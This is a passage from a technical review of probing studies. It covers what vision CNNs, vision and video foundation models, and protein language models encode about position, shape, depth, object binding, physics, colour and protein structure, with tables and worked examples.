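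Later studies support the link between categories and spatial properties. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks to estimate properties such as position and pose. These networks developed representations similar to those of networks trained on categories, especially in the early and middle layers. In *Category-Orthogonal Object Features Guide Information Processing in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Thorat (2021) applied linear probes for location, orientation and scale to networks that process an image over several time steps. Gunay and a co-author (2025) studied depth using 465 photographs of single objects. Predictions from VGG16 correlated at 0.77 with the object's depth. Because nearby objects look larger, the researchers also controlled for size, and the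 correlation was still 0.69.

### Position in the image

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) tested whether VGG16 and ResNet-152, both frozen after training on ImageNet, represent position within an image. A convolutional filter seems to have no way of doing this, because it has the same weights everywhere and sees only a small patch. Islam, Jia and Bruce took activations from five depths, resized them to a common 28 by 28 grid and trained a probe, a single convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters, to output a map of positions, such as a horizontal map whose values rise from left to right. The target map was the same for every image, so the probe could not succeed by recognising what an image contained. It had to produce different values at different places while applying the same weights everywhere.

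The probe was trained on 10,533 photographs and tested on a different dataset. The scores are Spearman rank correlations between the predicted and true maps. The central map has its highest values in the middle of the image.

| Probe applied to | Horizontal | Vertical | Central | Horizontal, all-black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
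| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The black images contain no cues to position, yet the probes did at least as well on them as on photographs. The position signal must therefore come from the network's own operations.

Its main source is zero padding. A 3 by 3 filter centred on a pixel at the edge reaches beyond the image, so most networks surround each grid with zeros to keep its size constant. The effect is easy to see in one dimension. Take a row of seven identical pixels and a filter that adds up each value and its two neighbours, with a zero beyond each end:

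| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

After one layer, only the values at the two ends differ from the rest. Each further layer carries the difference one step inwards, and by the third layer the distance to the nearest edge can be determined from any value. This filter is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish left from right, but an asymmetric one can.

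The scores by layer fit this account. Probes for the horizontal map scored 0.10, 0.34, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.66 at five increasing depths of VGG16. Deeper layers have more channels, which could explain some of the rise, but the score still improves between the last two, which have 512 each. Islam, Jia and Bruce also removed the padding from VGG16 without changing its weights, and the score for the horizontal map fell from 0.74 to 0.38. When they added two rows of zeros around the raw image, the probe's score on that image rose from 0.01 to 0.40. Removing the padding also disturbs a network trained with it, so the drop alone would be weak evidence, but it is convincing together with the gain from padding the raw image.

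Larger probes read position more accurately. On VGG16, the smallest probe, which looks at one grid cell at a time, scored 0.54. Probes with either 7 by 7 filters or three layers of 3 by 3 filters scored 0.83. These larger probes never scored above 0.06 for this map when applied to raw images, so the extra accuracy comes from information in the network's activations.

These comparisons use the raw image as the baseline, but an untrained network would have been a better one. In the example above, an untrained filter with all its weights set to 1 was enough to mark positions. The high scores on VGG16 are therefore evidence about the architecture and do not show that learning to name objects made the network represent position. But training does have an influence. Islam, Jia and Bruce trained two more copies of VGG16, one to label every pixel with its object class and one to find the most eye-catching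 region. Both tasks depend on location, and the scores for the horizontal map were 0.98 and 0.97.

In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) compared many ways of treating the image border and confirmed that zero padding drives the encoding of position. They also found that position information improves performance on some tasks and harms it on others. A second follow-up, *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), found that position information survives even when a network averages each channel over the whole grid, because the network encodes position across channels. If one channel responds mainly on the left and another mainly on the right, comparing their averages still shows which side something was on. Averaging before fitting a probe, as Alain and Bengio did on ResNet-50, is therefore not guaranteed to remove position information.

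### Shape and texture

Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed that networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, whereas people classify them by shape. They used a style-transfer algorithm to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Most networks classify a knife with the skin of an elephant as an elephant, while most people call it a knife. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked whether such networks still represent shape.

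Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested networks on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They measured shape bias, the share of answers that match the shape among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 28% for AlexNet, 20% for ResNet-50 and 11% for VGG16. Networks trained on central crops of photographs instead of random ones had a somewhat higher shape bias (38% for AlexNet and 28% for ResNet-50) but still preferred texture. They then froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 and trained linear probes on the conflicting images to predict either the shape or the texture, each with 16 classes, so chance is 6.25%. The test images used examples of shapes and textures that the probe had not seen.

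| Layer | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50, last block before averaging | 66.2 | 80.9 |

Shape is thus easy to decode from both networks, and in AlexNet it is even easier to decode than texture. The networks can still favor texture in their answers because their output layers and the probe apply different weights to the same activations. Suppose a representation contains a shape signal s and a texture signal t, each 1 for a knife and −1 for an elephant, and the network answers "knife" when 0.5s + 2t is positive. For the knife with elephant skin, s = 1 and t = −1, so the sum is −1.5 and the answer is "elephant". A shape probe uses only s, so it is right every time. In ordinary photographs of knives and elephants, s and t always agree, so the network's weights never cause an error that training would correct.

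The networks lose some shape information on the way to the output. Shape became harder to decode through AlexNet's fully connected layers, while texture became easier, and in ResNet-50 shape accuracy fell when the channels were averaged. A nearest-neighbour probe gave a more extreme result in a related version of ResNet-50, where an image's nearest neighbours shared its texture but not its shape in 60.5% of cases, and its shape but not its texture in only 4.3%. The nearest-neighbour probe picks up whichever property dominates the distances between images, whereas a linear probe can find a weaker signal and amplify it. Neither probe can show whether the shape signal affects the network's output, which requires an intervention on the activations.

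The exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall finding. People asked to name the texture in these images were right only 14.2% of the time, so AlexNet's texture score of 65.6% may be limited as much by the images as by the network. The style-transfer algorithm also relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so the test images are not independent of the type of network under study. Without an untrained baseline, it is unclear how much of the shape information came from training.

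Texture bias seems to come mostly from the training data. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture, the networks learned to classify them by shape about as easily as by texture. Random crops encourage texture bias, presumably because they often cut off an object's outline. Larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing convolution with local attention changed shape bias little (20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching convolutional network).

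Researchers have proposed many other training methods to reduce texture bias. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) retested a range of them on several datasets and found that some had no statistically significant effect. These results concern the networks' outputs, so they do not affect the finding that shape is decodable.

### What training strengthens and suppresses

In photographs, shape, texture and colour are correlated, so it is hard to tell which a network learned from. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this problem with synthetic images. Each image contained one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, placed at random and rotated by a small random angle. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to classify one of the three properties, then used linear probes to test the frozen networks for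 all three. They also probed untrained copies, a baseline that the shape and position studies lacked.

Probes decoded colour, shape and texture well above chance from the upper layers of the untrained networks. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture, and accuracy for colour was perfect at AlexNet's last convolutional layer. On a second dataset, of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, probes on the same layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, when chance was 4.3%. Much of the shape accuracy in networks trained on ImageNet could therefore come from the architecture.

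Training consistently made the property that the network learned to classify easier to decode, unless its score was already perfect. It made the other two properties harder to decode than in the untrained network, though their scores stayed above chance. A property can therefore score above chance even when training has partly suppressed it, and only a comparison with the untrained network shows this.

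Hermann and Lampinen then made two properties perfectly correlated, so that either was enough to predict the label. For instance, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape when these two were paired, and shape was much easier to decode than texture. The order was the same in the untrained networks. In some AlexNet layers, the weaker property of the pair was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

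In other experiments, a second property predicted the label only part of the time. After training, this property was generally as hard to decode as in the untrained network, or harder, and the size of the drop hardly depended on how strongly it correlated with the first property. It became slightly easier to decode only when the two properties matched in 90% of images.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easy cue over a more reliable one. They trained a small fully connected network on inputs of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits contained a cue that a single linear layer can read. The other 16 contained a cue that requires the "exactly one of two" computation, which no linear layer can perform. The difficult cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied mainly on the easy cue when that cue matched the label 80% of the time. Probes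 could reliably decode the difficult cue only when the network used it, and nonlinear probes recovered little more. But probes could still decode individual input digits with about 80% accuracy even when those digits were irrelevant to the label. Simple properties can thus remain in a representation without being useful, while a property that takes several steps to compute seems to appear only if the network uses it.

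Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks suppress unused properties seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that position became easier to read as a network learned categories. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Hermann and Lampinen's networks could solve theirs with a single property and treat the others as noise. Recognising many kinds of object in varied scenes probably requires several cues, and some of these also help to locate the object. Hermann and Lampinen did not probe for position, so their experiments do not resolve the conflict. Their training sets were also small, with 3,430 images in the basic version and more than a million in ImageNet. The order of preference they found (colour, then shape, then texture) differs from the texture preference of networks trained on ImageNet, so it cannot be a fixed property of AlexNet or ResNet-50.

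## What do newer vision models encode about objects, depth and motion?

Most of the networks in the previous section learned from class labels. Most newer vision models learn from other tasks, on many more images. Few of those tasks involve labels for depth, object boundaries or physical plausibility, so probes for these properties test what a network learns about a scene as a by-product of its training.

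### Pretraining objectives

Self-distillation uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. They receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the output of the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. DINO uses only this task. iBOT adds a second task, in which the student learns to match the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from the student. DINOv2 uses both tasks to train on 142 million selected images, and DINOv3 is its successor.

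CLIP has an image network and a text network, which learn from 400 million captioned images to place each image close to its own caption and far from other captions. SigLIP is similar but scores each image-caption pair separately. MAE (masked autoencoder) receives a quarter of an image's patches and learns to fill in the pixels of the rest.

Among video models, VideoMAE is trained to reconstruct the pixels of hidden regions, while V-JEPA is trained to predict a network's representation of those regions. Video generators such as WAN2.1 and LTX-Video are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from a video. To probe one, researchers add some noise to a real video, run a single denoising step and record the model's activations.

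### Depth and surface orientation

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) trained probes for depth and surface orientation on more than 20 frozen networks. They saw no reason why a network should encode depth linearly, so they used a nonlinear convolutional probe that combines activations from several layers. For each pixel, the depth probe assigns a probability to each of 256 distances and outputs the average distance, weighted by those probabilities.

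The table shows results for some of the networks, all of which are vision transformers of the same size class except Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The depth columns give the percentage of pixels for which the predicted and true depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25. The last column gives the percentage for which the predicted surface direction is within 11.25° of the true one.

| Model | Pretraining | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Orientation, rooms |
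|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| DeiT III | Class labels | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generation | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 |
| DINO | Self-distillation | 80.4 | 56.6 | 49.1 |
| MAE | Masked reconstruction | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 |
| SigLIP | Image-text matching | 63.8 | 36.5 | 30.7 |
| CLIP | Image-text matching | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 |

A probe this large can learn some of the depth estimation itself, and the comparison has no untrained baseline to show how much. But the same probe scores 41 points lower on CLIP than on DINOv2, so most of DINOv2's score cannot come from the probe alone. On CLIP and MAE, the probe seemed to rely on rough regularities, such as floor pixels being close. DINOv2 also outperformed MiDaS, a larger network trained to estimate depth (78.7% for rooms).

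DINOv2's result for rooms may involve some leakage, because its developers used the room dataset, NYUv2, among others to select the training images. The effect is probably small. The large iBOT model, trained on the general-purpose ImageNet-22k, reaches 91.1% for rooms, compared with 94.8% for the large DINOv2. DINOv2 also leads on the separate dataset of objects.

### Consistency across viewpoints

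El Banani and colleagues also tested whether a network represents the same point on an object similarly from different viewpoints. They did this without training a probe, by matching each location in one photograph to the location in another with the most similar vector. They kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches and counted how many were close to the correct point. When the viewpoint changed by less than 30°, about 91% of matches were correct for both DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion. When it changed by 90° to 120°, 32% were correct for DINOv2 and 11% for Stable Diffusion.

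Some decline is unavoidable because the two photographs then have less visible surface in common. But this affects all networks equally, so it cannot explain why two networks that performed equally well for small changes differ by a factor of three for large ones.

A network can do well on depth but badly on matching because depth can be read from features that depend on the viewpoint. For example, the vector for each of a bench's two identical legs might consist of the leg's distance from the camera and its horizontal position in the image.

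| Leg | Seen from the front | Seen from behind |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

A depth probe reads the first number and is right in all four cases. Matching by similarity is wrong both times because it pairs leg A in the first image with leg B in the second, which has an identical vector.

After a large change of viewpoint, Stable Diffusion confuses one chair leg with another, or one corner of the seat with another, but rarely a leg with a corner. It still correctly matches unique parts, such as the nose of an aeroplane. Its vectors seem to combine the type of part with its position in the image. This also explains why networks do well on benchmarks that involve matching, say, the left ears of two different dogs. Most photographs show animals from similar angles, so the type of part and its rough position are enough.

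The two tests also differ in method. Matching by similarity works like a nearest-neighbour probe, so it can miss information that a trained probe would find. Poor matching is therefore weaker evidence of missing information than a poor probe score.

### Reconstructing a scene

*Feat2GS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested vision models on several views of a scene together, without needing 3D labels. The probe, a small two-layer network, turns the representation of each pixel into a 3D Gaussian, a soft blob with a position, shape, opacity and colour. A program renders the blobs as an image, and the probe learns to reproduce two to seven photographs of the scene. The score is how closely renderings from new viewpoints match real photographs, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels (dB). A gain of 3 dB roughly halves the squared error.

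The baseline replaces the network's representation with each pixel's colour, its coordinates and the number of the photograph. In one version of the test, the representation determines only the geometry, and the colours can take any values. All ten networks beat the baseline by at least 3.2 dB on each of six datasets, but the best and worst networks never differed by more than 0.7 dB. CLIP, which did badly on depth, beat DINOv2 on four of the six datasets.

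The probes' different designs may explain this. El Banani and colleagues' depth probe has to learn one rule that works for new rooms and objects. The *Feat2GS* probe learns each scene separately and starts from a rough 3D reconstruction by DUSt3R, a network with 3D training. It therefore needs features that distinguish the points of one scene and stay consistent across its photographs, but they need not mean the same thing in another scene.

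The best model overall in *Feat2GS* was RADIO, which learned from the outputs of DINOv2, CLIP and a segmentation network and used no 3D data. DUSt3R and its successor MASt3R, which were trained on 3D data, were also among the best. *Feat2GS* concludes from their results that 3D training data is crucial for geometry, but RADIO's result shows that such data isn't necessary, though it may help.

In another version, where the representation determines only the colours, the baseline had a higher PSNR than every network on all six datasets. A plausible reason is that self-distillation varies the colours and sharpness of its crops, which trains the network to ignore these differences. MAE's training only crops images, and its renderings kept more fine texture than most.

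### Depth and camera movement in video models

In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a probe, a four-layer transformer, the representations of four frames from a video. The probe predicted the depth of each pixel, its 3D position relative to the first camera, and the camera's movement. The reference values came from VGGT, a 3D reconstruction network that processed all the frames, so the errors measure disagreement with VGGT.

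The table shows results for large, cluttered scenes. Lower is better, and the last column is for a probe with half as many channels.

| Model | Pretraining | Position error | Depth error | Position error, smaller probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Single images | 2.81 | 0.53 | 3.34 |
| V-JEPA | Predicting hidden regions of video | 1.58 | 0.61 | 1.71 |
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 1.38 | 0.51 | 1.55 |
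| WAN2.1-14B | Video generation | 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

WAN2.1 outperformed Fast3R even though Fast3R was trained to reconstruct 3D scenes. Fast3R did slightly better on a second dataset of single objects (0.26 against 0.28), but its training data included that dataset.

DINOv2 has a lower depth error than V-JEPA but a much higher position error. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so only the probe can combine information across frames. A video model already does this before the probe receives its features. The position error therefore reflects both what a network learned about space and whether its architecture lets frames interact. Testing an untrained video model would help separate the two.

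The smaller probe was less accurate on every network but ranked them in the same order. WAN2.1's lead over Fast3R shrank from 24% to 15%, so the size of the gap depends on the probe. The smaller probe still has four layers of attention, so this test does not show that a linear probe would give the same ranking.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the matching test on the videos of single objects. DINOv2 matched points across views very well but was worst at predicting their positions. Diffusion models matched worse than other networks with similar position errors, probably because the added noise makes two vectors for the same point differ. This noise may also explain Stable Diffusion's low matching scores. Matching is therefore a poor way to compare different types of model.

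### Which patches belong to one object

To recognise an object, a network has to combine information from all the patches that the object covers. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a probe can tell from the vectors x and y of two patches if they belong to the same object. They compared several probes:

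- The linear probe computes a weighted sum of x plus the same weighted sum of y.
- The quadratic probe projects both vectors onto a few directions and multiplies the results, so it can respond to combinations of the two. A restricted version only multiplies each activation in x by the same activation in y.
- The pointwise probe first predicts which object or class each patch belongs to, then compares the two predictions.

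The linear probe has the same problem as a linear probe on the two binary inputs in the first section. Suppose patches of a cup have the value 1 and patches of a plate have the value −1. Two cup patches add up to 2, two plate patches to −2, and a mixed pair to 0, so no single threshold on the sum separates matching pairs from mixed ones. A threshold on the product does separate them, because the product is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for mixed ones.

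On DINOv2, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers on. It reached 90.2% about three quarters of the way through the large version, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It also beat the pointwise probes, which suggests that the network represents more than the class of each patch. Results for other networks of the same size depended on pretraining:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gain over always answering "different" |
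|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| Trained on class labels | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 3.7 |

MAE has a similar architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain the higher scores. Li, Salehi and colleagues also removed the signal the probe had found from the activations, and the network then did worse on other tasks and on its own pretraining objective. This suggests that the network uses something in the directions they removed, though those directions may also carry information about an object's class.

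The overall accuracy leaves open what the signal represents. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well just by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the result depends on distance. On DINOv3, the average probability that the probe assigned to "same object" for two patches of a large object fell from 0.74 when they were less than 3 patches apart to 0.50 at 22 to 32 patches. The curve fits

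P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance, λ is how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level at which it settles. On COCO, a second set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. Three types of probe all showed the decline, although its size on DINOv3 ranged from 0.19 to 0.44.

Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches look alike. Singal's comparison of objects from the same class is more informative. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two of different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or size did not change this. The gap was only 5 to 6 points on a simple measure of similarity between the vectors, so similar appearance explains less than half of the effect.

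DINO models thus encode more about two patches than their closeness and similarity, but they don't fully encode whether the patches belong to the same individual object. The signal is reliable for small objects, weak for large ones, and partly reflects object class. Singal found the same pattern in CLIP, but on MAE the probe was barely better than chance.

### Intuitive physics

If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, people notice that something is wrong. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish possible from impossible events in two collections of video.

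IntPhys2 contains 253 simulated scenes, each with two possible and two impossible clips. A probe gets a scene right only if it rates both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. There are six ways to choose which two of the four clips rank highest, so random ratings succeed 17% of the time. Punzo and colleagues also used 4,943 pairs of similar videos from the other collection, MVP, each with one plausible and one implausible video. The probe has to classify both videos in a pair correctly, which independent guesses would achieve 25% of the time.

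The linear probe and the small nonlinear probe received the average of all vectors in a clip. The attention probe received every vector separately, so it could compare different moments. The table shows the percentage of pairs or scenes that each probe got right at its best layer.

| Model | MVP, linear | MVP, nonlinear | MVP, attention | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, nonlinear | IntPhys2, attention |
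|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 |

On MVP, LTX-Video scores highest with a linear probe and lowest with an attention probe. V-JEPA leads VideoMAE by 23 points with the nonlinear probe but only 3 with the attention probe. Rankings of these models therefore hold only for the probe used. Scores on IntPhys2 are also imprecise because the test set has only 51 scenes, each worth 2 points. V-JEPA 2 scored 66.0%, but its score varied by about 12 points between training runs.

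Results were weakest in early layers and strongest in middle to late layers. With the nonlinear probe on V-JEPA 2, accuracy on MVP rose from 52% a quarter of the way through the network to 86% at the end. Accuracy on IntPhys2 rose from 16%, which is chance, to 54% three quarters of the way through.

When Punzo and colleagues retrained the attention probe on random labels as a control, it got only 9% to 17% of MVP pairs right, so its high scores depended on the real labels. Repeating a single frame for the whole clip lowered the MVP scores by 72 to 84 points, and shuffling the frames lowered them by 14 to 49. The probes therefore used more than the appearance of a single frame. But they were trained only on normal video, so part of these losses may come from the unfamiliar input. A stricter test would train a new probe on shuffled clips.

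On IntPhys2, shuffling the frames made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1's score with either the linear or the attention probe. A correct answer on this benchmark does not always depend on the order of events. The MVP training and test videos also share a few sources and question types, such as whether a ball's path is plausible. A probe trained on 2,965 pairs can learn what violations look like in these particular set-ups. The results show that the information needed to recognise these violations is decodable, but not that the models represent general rules such as "objects continue to exist when hidden".

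### The usual colour of an object

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) asked whether a probe can read "yellow" from a network's representation of a banana in a grey photograph. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, each kind having one of ten typical colours. They converted the photographs to grey and evened out the brightness so that light objects would not stand out.

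The linear probe trained on some kinds of object and predicted the colours of others, so it could not simply memorise that bananas are yellow. Always choosing the most common colour is right 14.0% of the time. At the best layer, the probe got 43.8% on DINOv2, 42.4% on SigLIP, 41.5% on CLIP, 40.3% on MAE and 40.2% on Swin-V2, another vision transformer. These differences are too small to rank the networks, since the 95% confidence interval for DINOv2 runs from 37% to 51%. On colour photographs, the scores were between 76% and 82%.

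To test whether traces of the real colour survived the conversion to grey, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva also converted pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. Probes could not recover the unusual colour, but they could still predict the usual one.

The colour signal is related to object recognition. Both colour and object identity became easier to decode from the early to the middle layers, though in MAE, SigLIP and DINOv2 colour became somewhat harder to decode again in the last layers. In 55% to 65% of cases in the later layers of most networks, the colour probe chose the typical colour of whatever object a second probe had identified. It chose the correct colour less often, so the two probes must sometimes have made matching mistakes.

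This does not prove that the networks store a colour for each object, because colours are unevenly distributed over types of object. Many vegetables are green, for example, so a probe that recognises only "vegetable" would beat 14% without distinguishing one vegetable from another. A baseline that predicts colour from such broad categories would show how much of the 44% requires more than the broad category. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better (41.8% for the smallest, 48.0% for the largest), but they also recognised the objects better.

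A second experiment shows how a linear probe can miss information. Molmo and mPLUG-Owl connect CLIP to a language model and train the two together. After this training, colour and object identity were harder to decode from the CLIP part but became easy to decode again in the language model. The language model receives the image only through CLIP, so by the data-processing inequality CLIP must still have encoded the information, but in a form that was harder for a linear probe to read.

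### Objective, data or probe?

The table below compares three networks on four of these tests. The scene column shows the average PSNR over the six *Feat2GS* datasets when the representation determines only the geometry. The same-object column shows results for large versions of the networks, and the other columns show results for base versions.

| Model | Depth, rooms (%) | Scene geometry (dB) | Same object (%) | Usual colour (%) |
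|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.4 | 19.6 | 90.2 | 43.8 |
| CLIP | 52.1 | 19.6 | 82.9 | 41.5 |
| MAE | 67.9 | 19.5 | 76.3 | 40.3 |
| Baseline | – | 15.0 | 72.6 | 14.0 |

DINOv2 is clearly better on depth and on grouping patches into objects, but the networks perform about equally on the other two tests. CLIP is worse than MAE on depth but better on grouping. Therefore, no training objective produces a representation that is better or worse for everything.

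The best evidence that the training objective matters comes from MAE, DINO and iBOT, three of the networks that El Banani and colleagues tested. All three have the same architecture and learned from the same 1.3 million ImageNet images. MAE's depth scores were 67.9% for rooms and 36.3% for objects, compared with 80.4% and 56.6% for DINO and 83.9% and 57.1% for iBOT. The probe was nonlinear, so MAE's low scores are not simply due to it encoding depth in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Other training details, such as how each method varies its images, also differ and may contribute to the gap.

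The amount of training data explains less of the difference between models. DINO scores 28 points higher than CLIP on depth, although CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images. Replacing CLIP's private dataset with a public one, LAION, changed its depth score only from 52.1% to 52.5%. More data can still help a given method. Moving from ImageNet to the bigger ImageNet-22k raised the score of the large version of iBOT from 85.1% to 91.1%.

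Architecture can matter more than either. With the same image-text objective and the LAION data, replacing the vision transformer with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, raised the depth score from 52.5% to 78.1%. Among networks trained on class labels, however, ConvNeXt scored lower than the transformer (80.2% against 86.9%). CLIP's weakness on depth is therefore specific to the combination of image-text matching and a vision transformer, and its cause is still unknown.

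The choice of probe strongly affects results for video models. Replacing the linear probe with the attention probe moved LTX-Video from the highest score on MVP to the lowest. Punzo and colleagues also compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE at the same size, and neither was consistently better. Enlarging WAN2.1 from 1.3 to 14 billion weights reduced its position error by 23%, while enlarging CogVideoX, an older video generator, from 2 to 5 billion increased it by 2%. Huang and colleagues suspect that data made the difference, because WAN2.1's developers added high-quality video for the larger version, while CogVideoX's developers mainly enlarged the network. They could not test this because no public video models differ only in the amount of training data.

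## What do protein language models encode about residues and whole proteins?

Like most newer vision models, protein language models are trained without labels for the properties that researchers later probe, such as the local shape of the protein chain or where in the cell the protein works.

### One prediction per residue or one per protein

A residue probe takes the vector of a single residue. A protein probe usually takes the average of all the residue vectors, because chains vary in length but a probe needs an input of fixed size. If h₁ to h_L are the vectors of a protein with L residues, a linear probe on the average computes

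w·(h₁ + … + h_L)/L + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·h_L + b)]/L

The right-hand side shows that this probe scores each residue separately and then averages the scores. It can measure that 40% of the residues lie in helices, but not whether the helices come before or after the strands.

Averaging also dilutes signals from short stretches of a protein. Suppose a stretch of 10 residues directs a protein to a certain part of the cell, and each of these residues adds 5 to the probe's total score before averaging. The stretch raises the average by 1 in a chain of 50 residues, but only by 0.1 in a chain of 500, where ordinary differences between proteins may hide it.

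Averaging loses less information if the network has already spread it along the chain. Attention can copy the fact that a protein starts with such a signal into the vectors of all its residues, and averaging then preserves it. However, pretraining encourages this copying only if it helps the network predict amino acids.

### SeqVec

*Modeling aspects of the language of life through transfer-learning protein sequences* (Heinzinger, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2019) is an early study that tested predictions about both residues and whole proteins. The researchers trained ELMo, the language network that Hewitt and Liang probed, on 33 million protein sequences instead of text and called the result SeqVec. SeqVec learns to predict each amino acid from those before it and, separately, from those after it.

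The probes are small nonlinear networks. The residue probe has two layers of filters, each seven residues wide, so its prediction for a residue also draws on the six neighbours on either side. This makes one-hot coding a fairer baseline than it usually is for residues. A second baseline, ProtVec, assigns each run of three residues the same vector regardless of context. A third input is the profile, which lists how often each amino acid occurs at each position in an alignment of related proteins.

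The results are for 115 test proteins, none of which shared more than 25% of its sequence with any protein used to train the probes. Secondary structure is divided into three classes, and disorder is scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient.

| Input to the probe | Secondary structure (%) | Disorder |
|---|---|---|
| ProtVec | 66.0 | 0.470 |
| One-hot | 70.1 | 0.476 |
| SeqVec | 79.1 | 0.591 |
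| Profile | 81.1 | 0.516 |
| Profile and SeqVec | 82.4 | 0.585 |

On secondary structure prediction, SeqVec scores 9 points above one-hot coding and 2 points below the profile. Adding SeqVec to the profile raises the score by only 1.3 points, so the two probably contain much the same information about secondary structure. NetSurfP-2.0, the best method at the time, reached 85.3% using profiles and a far larger predictor.

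SeqVec has a clear advantage on disorder, whereas Martínez and colleagues found that pretraining hardly helps with this property. The results apparently differ because a large network can learn from the disorder labels what a small probe has to get from pretraining. Martínez and colleagues trained a whole network of 150 million weights on the labels, while Heinzinger and colleagues used a tiny probe that takes in only 13 residues at a time.

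For whole proteins, Heinzinger and colleagues averaged the residue vectors and trained a network with one small hidden layer on the result. The network identified the correct part of the cell, out of ten, for 68% of proteins, compared with 42% for ProtVec and 78% for DeepLoc, a specialised method that uses profiles. It correctly classified 87% of proteins as membrane-bound or water-soluble, compared with 78% for ProtVec and 92% for DeepLoc.

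Heinzinger and colleagues also plotted the averaged vectors with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay together. Proteins that work outside the cell formed a cluster, but mitochondrial proteins did not. The trained network could still classify mitochondrial proteins reliably, so the lack of a cluster in such a plot is poor evidence that the vectors lack that information.

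SeqVec had no untrained baseline, but *ProtTrans* (2020) added one for maps of this kind, using newer networks. Averaged vectors from the trained networks grouped proteins by structural class and, to some extent, by function, while vectors from a copy with random weights showed no such pattern.

### Secondary structure and distant relatives in ESM-1b

In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021) trained ESM-1b and several other transformers to fill in hidden amino acids. They fitted a linear probe on 15,297 proteins of known structure to predict eight classes of secondary structure.

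Rives and colleagues split their data using a standard classification of proteins, holding out whole families in one test and whole folds in another. A family contains clearly related proteins, a superfamily combines families that probably share a distant ancestor, and a fold combines superfamilies with the same overall shape.

| Input to the linear probe | New families (%) | New folds (%) |
|---|---|---|
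| Untrained transformer, 34 layers | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| Profile | 47.9 | 48.0 |
| 6 layers, 43 million weights | 62.4 | 61.8 |
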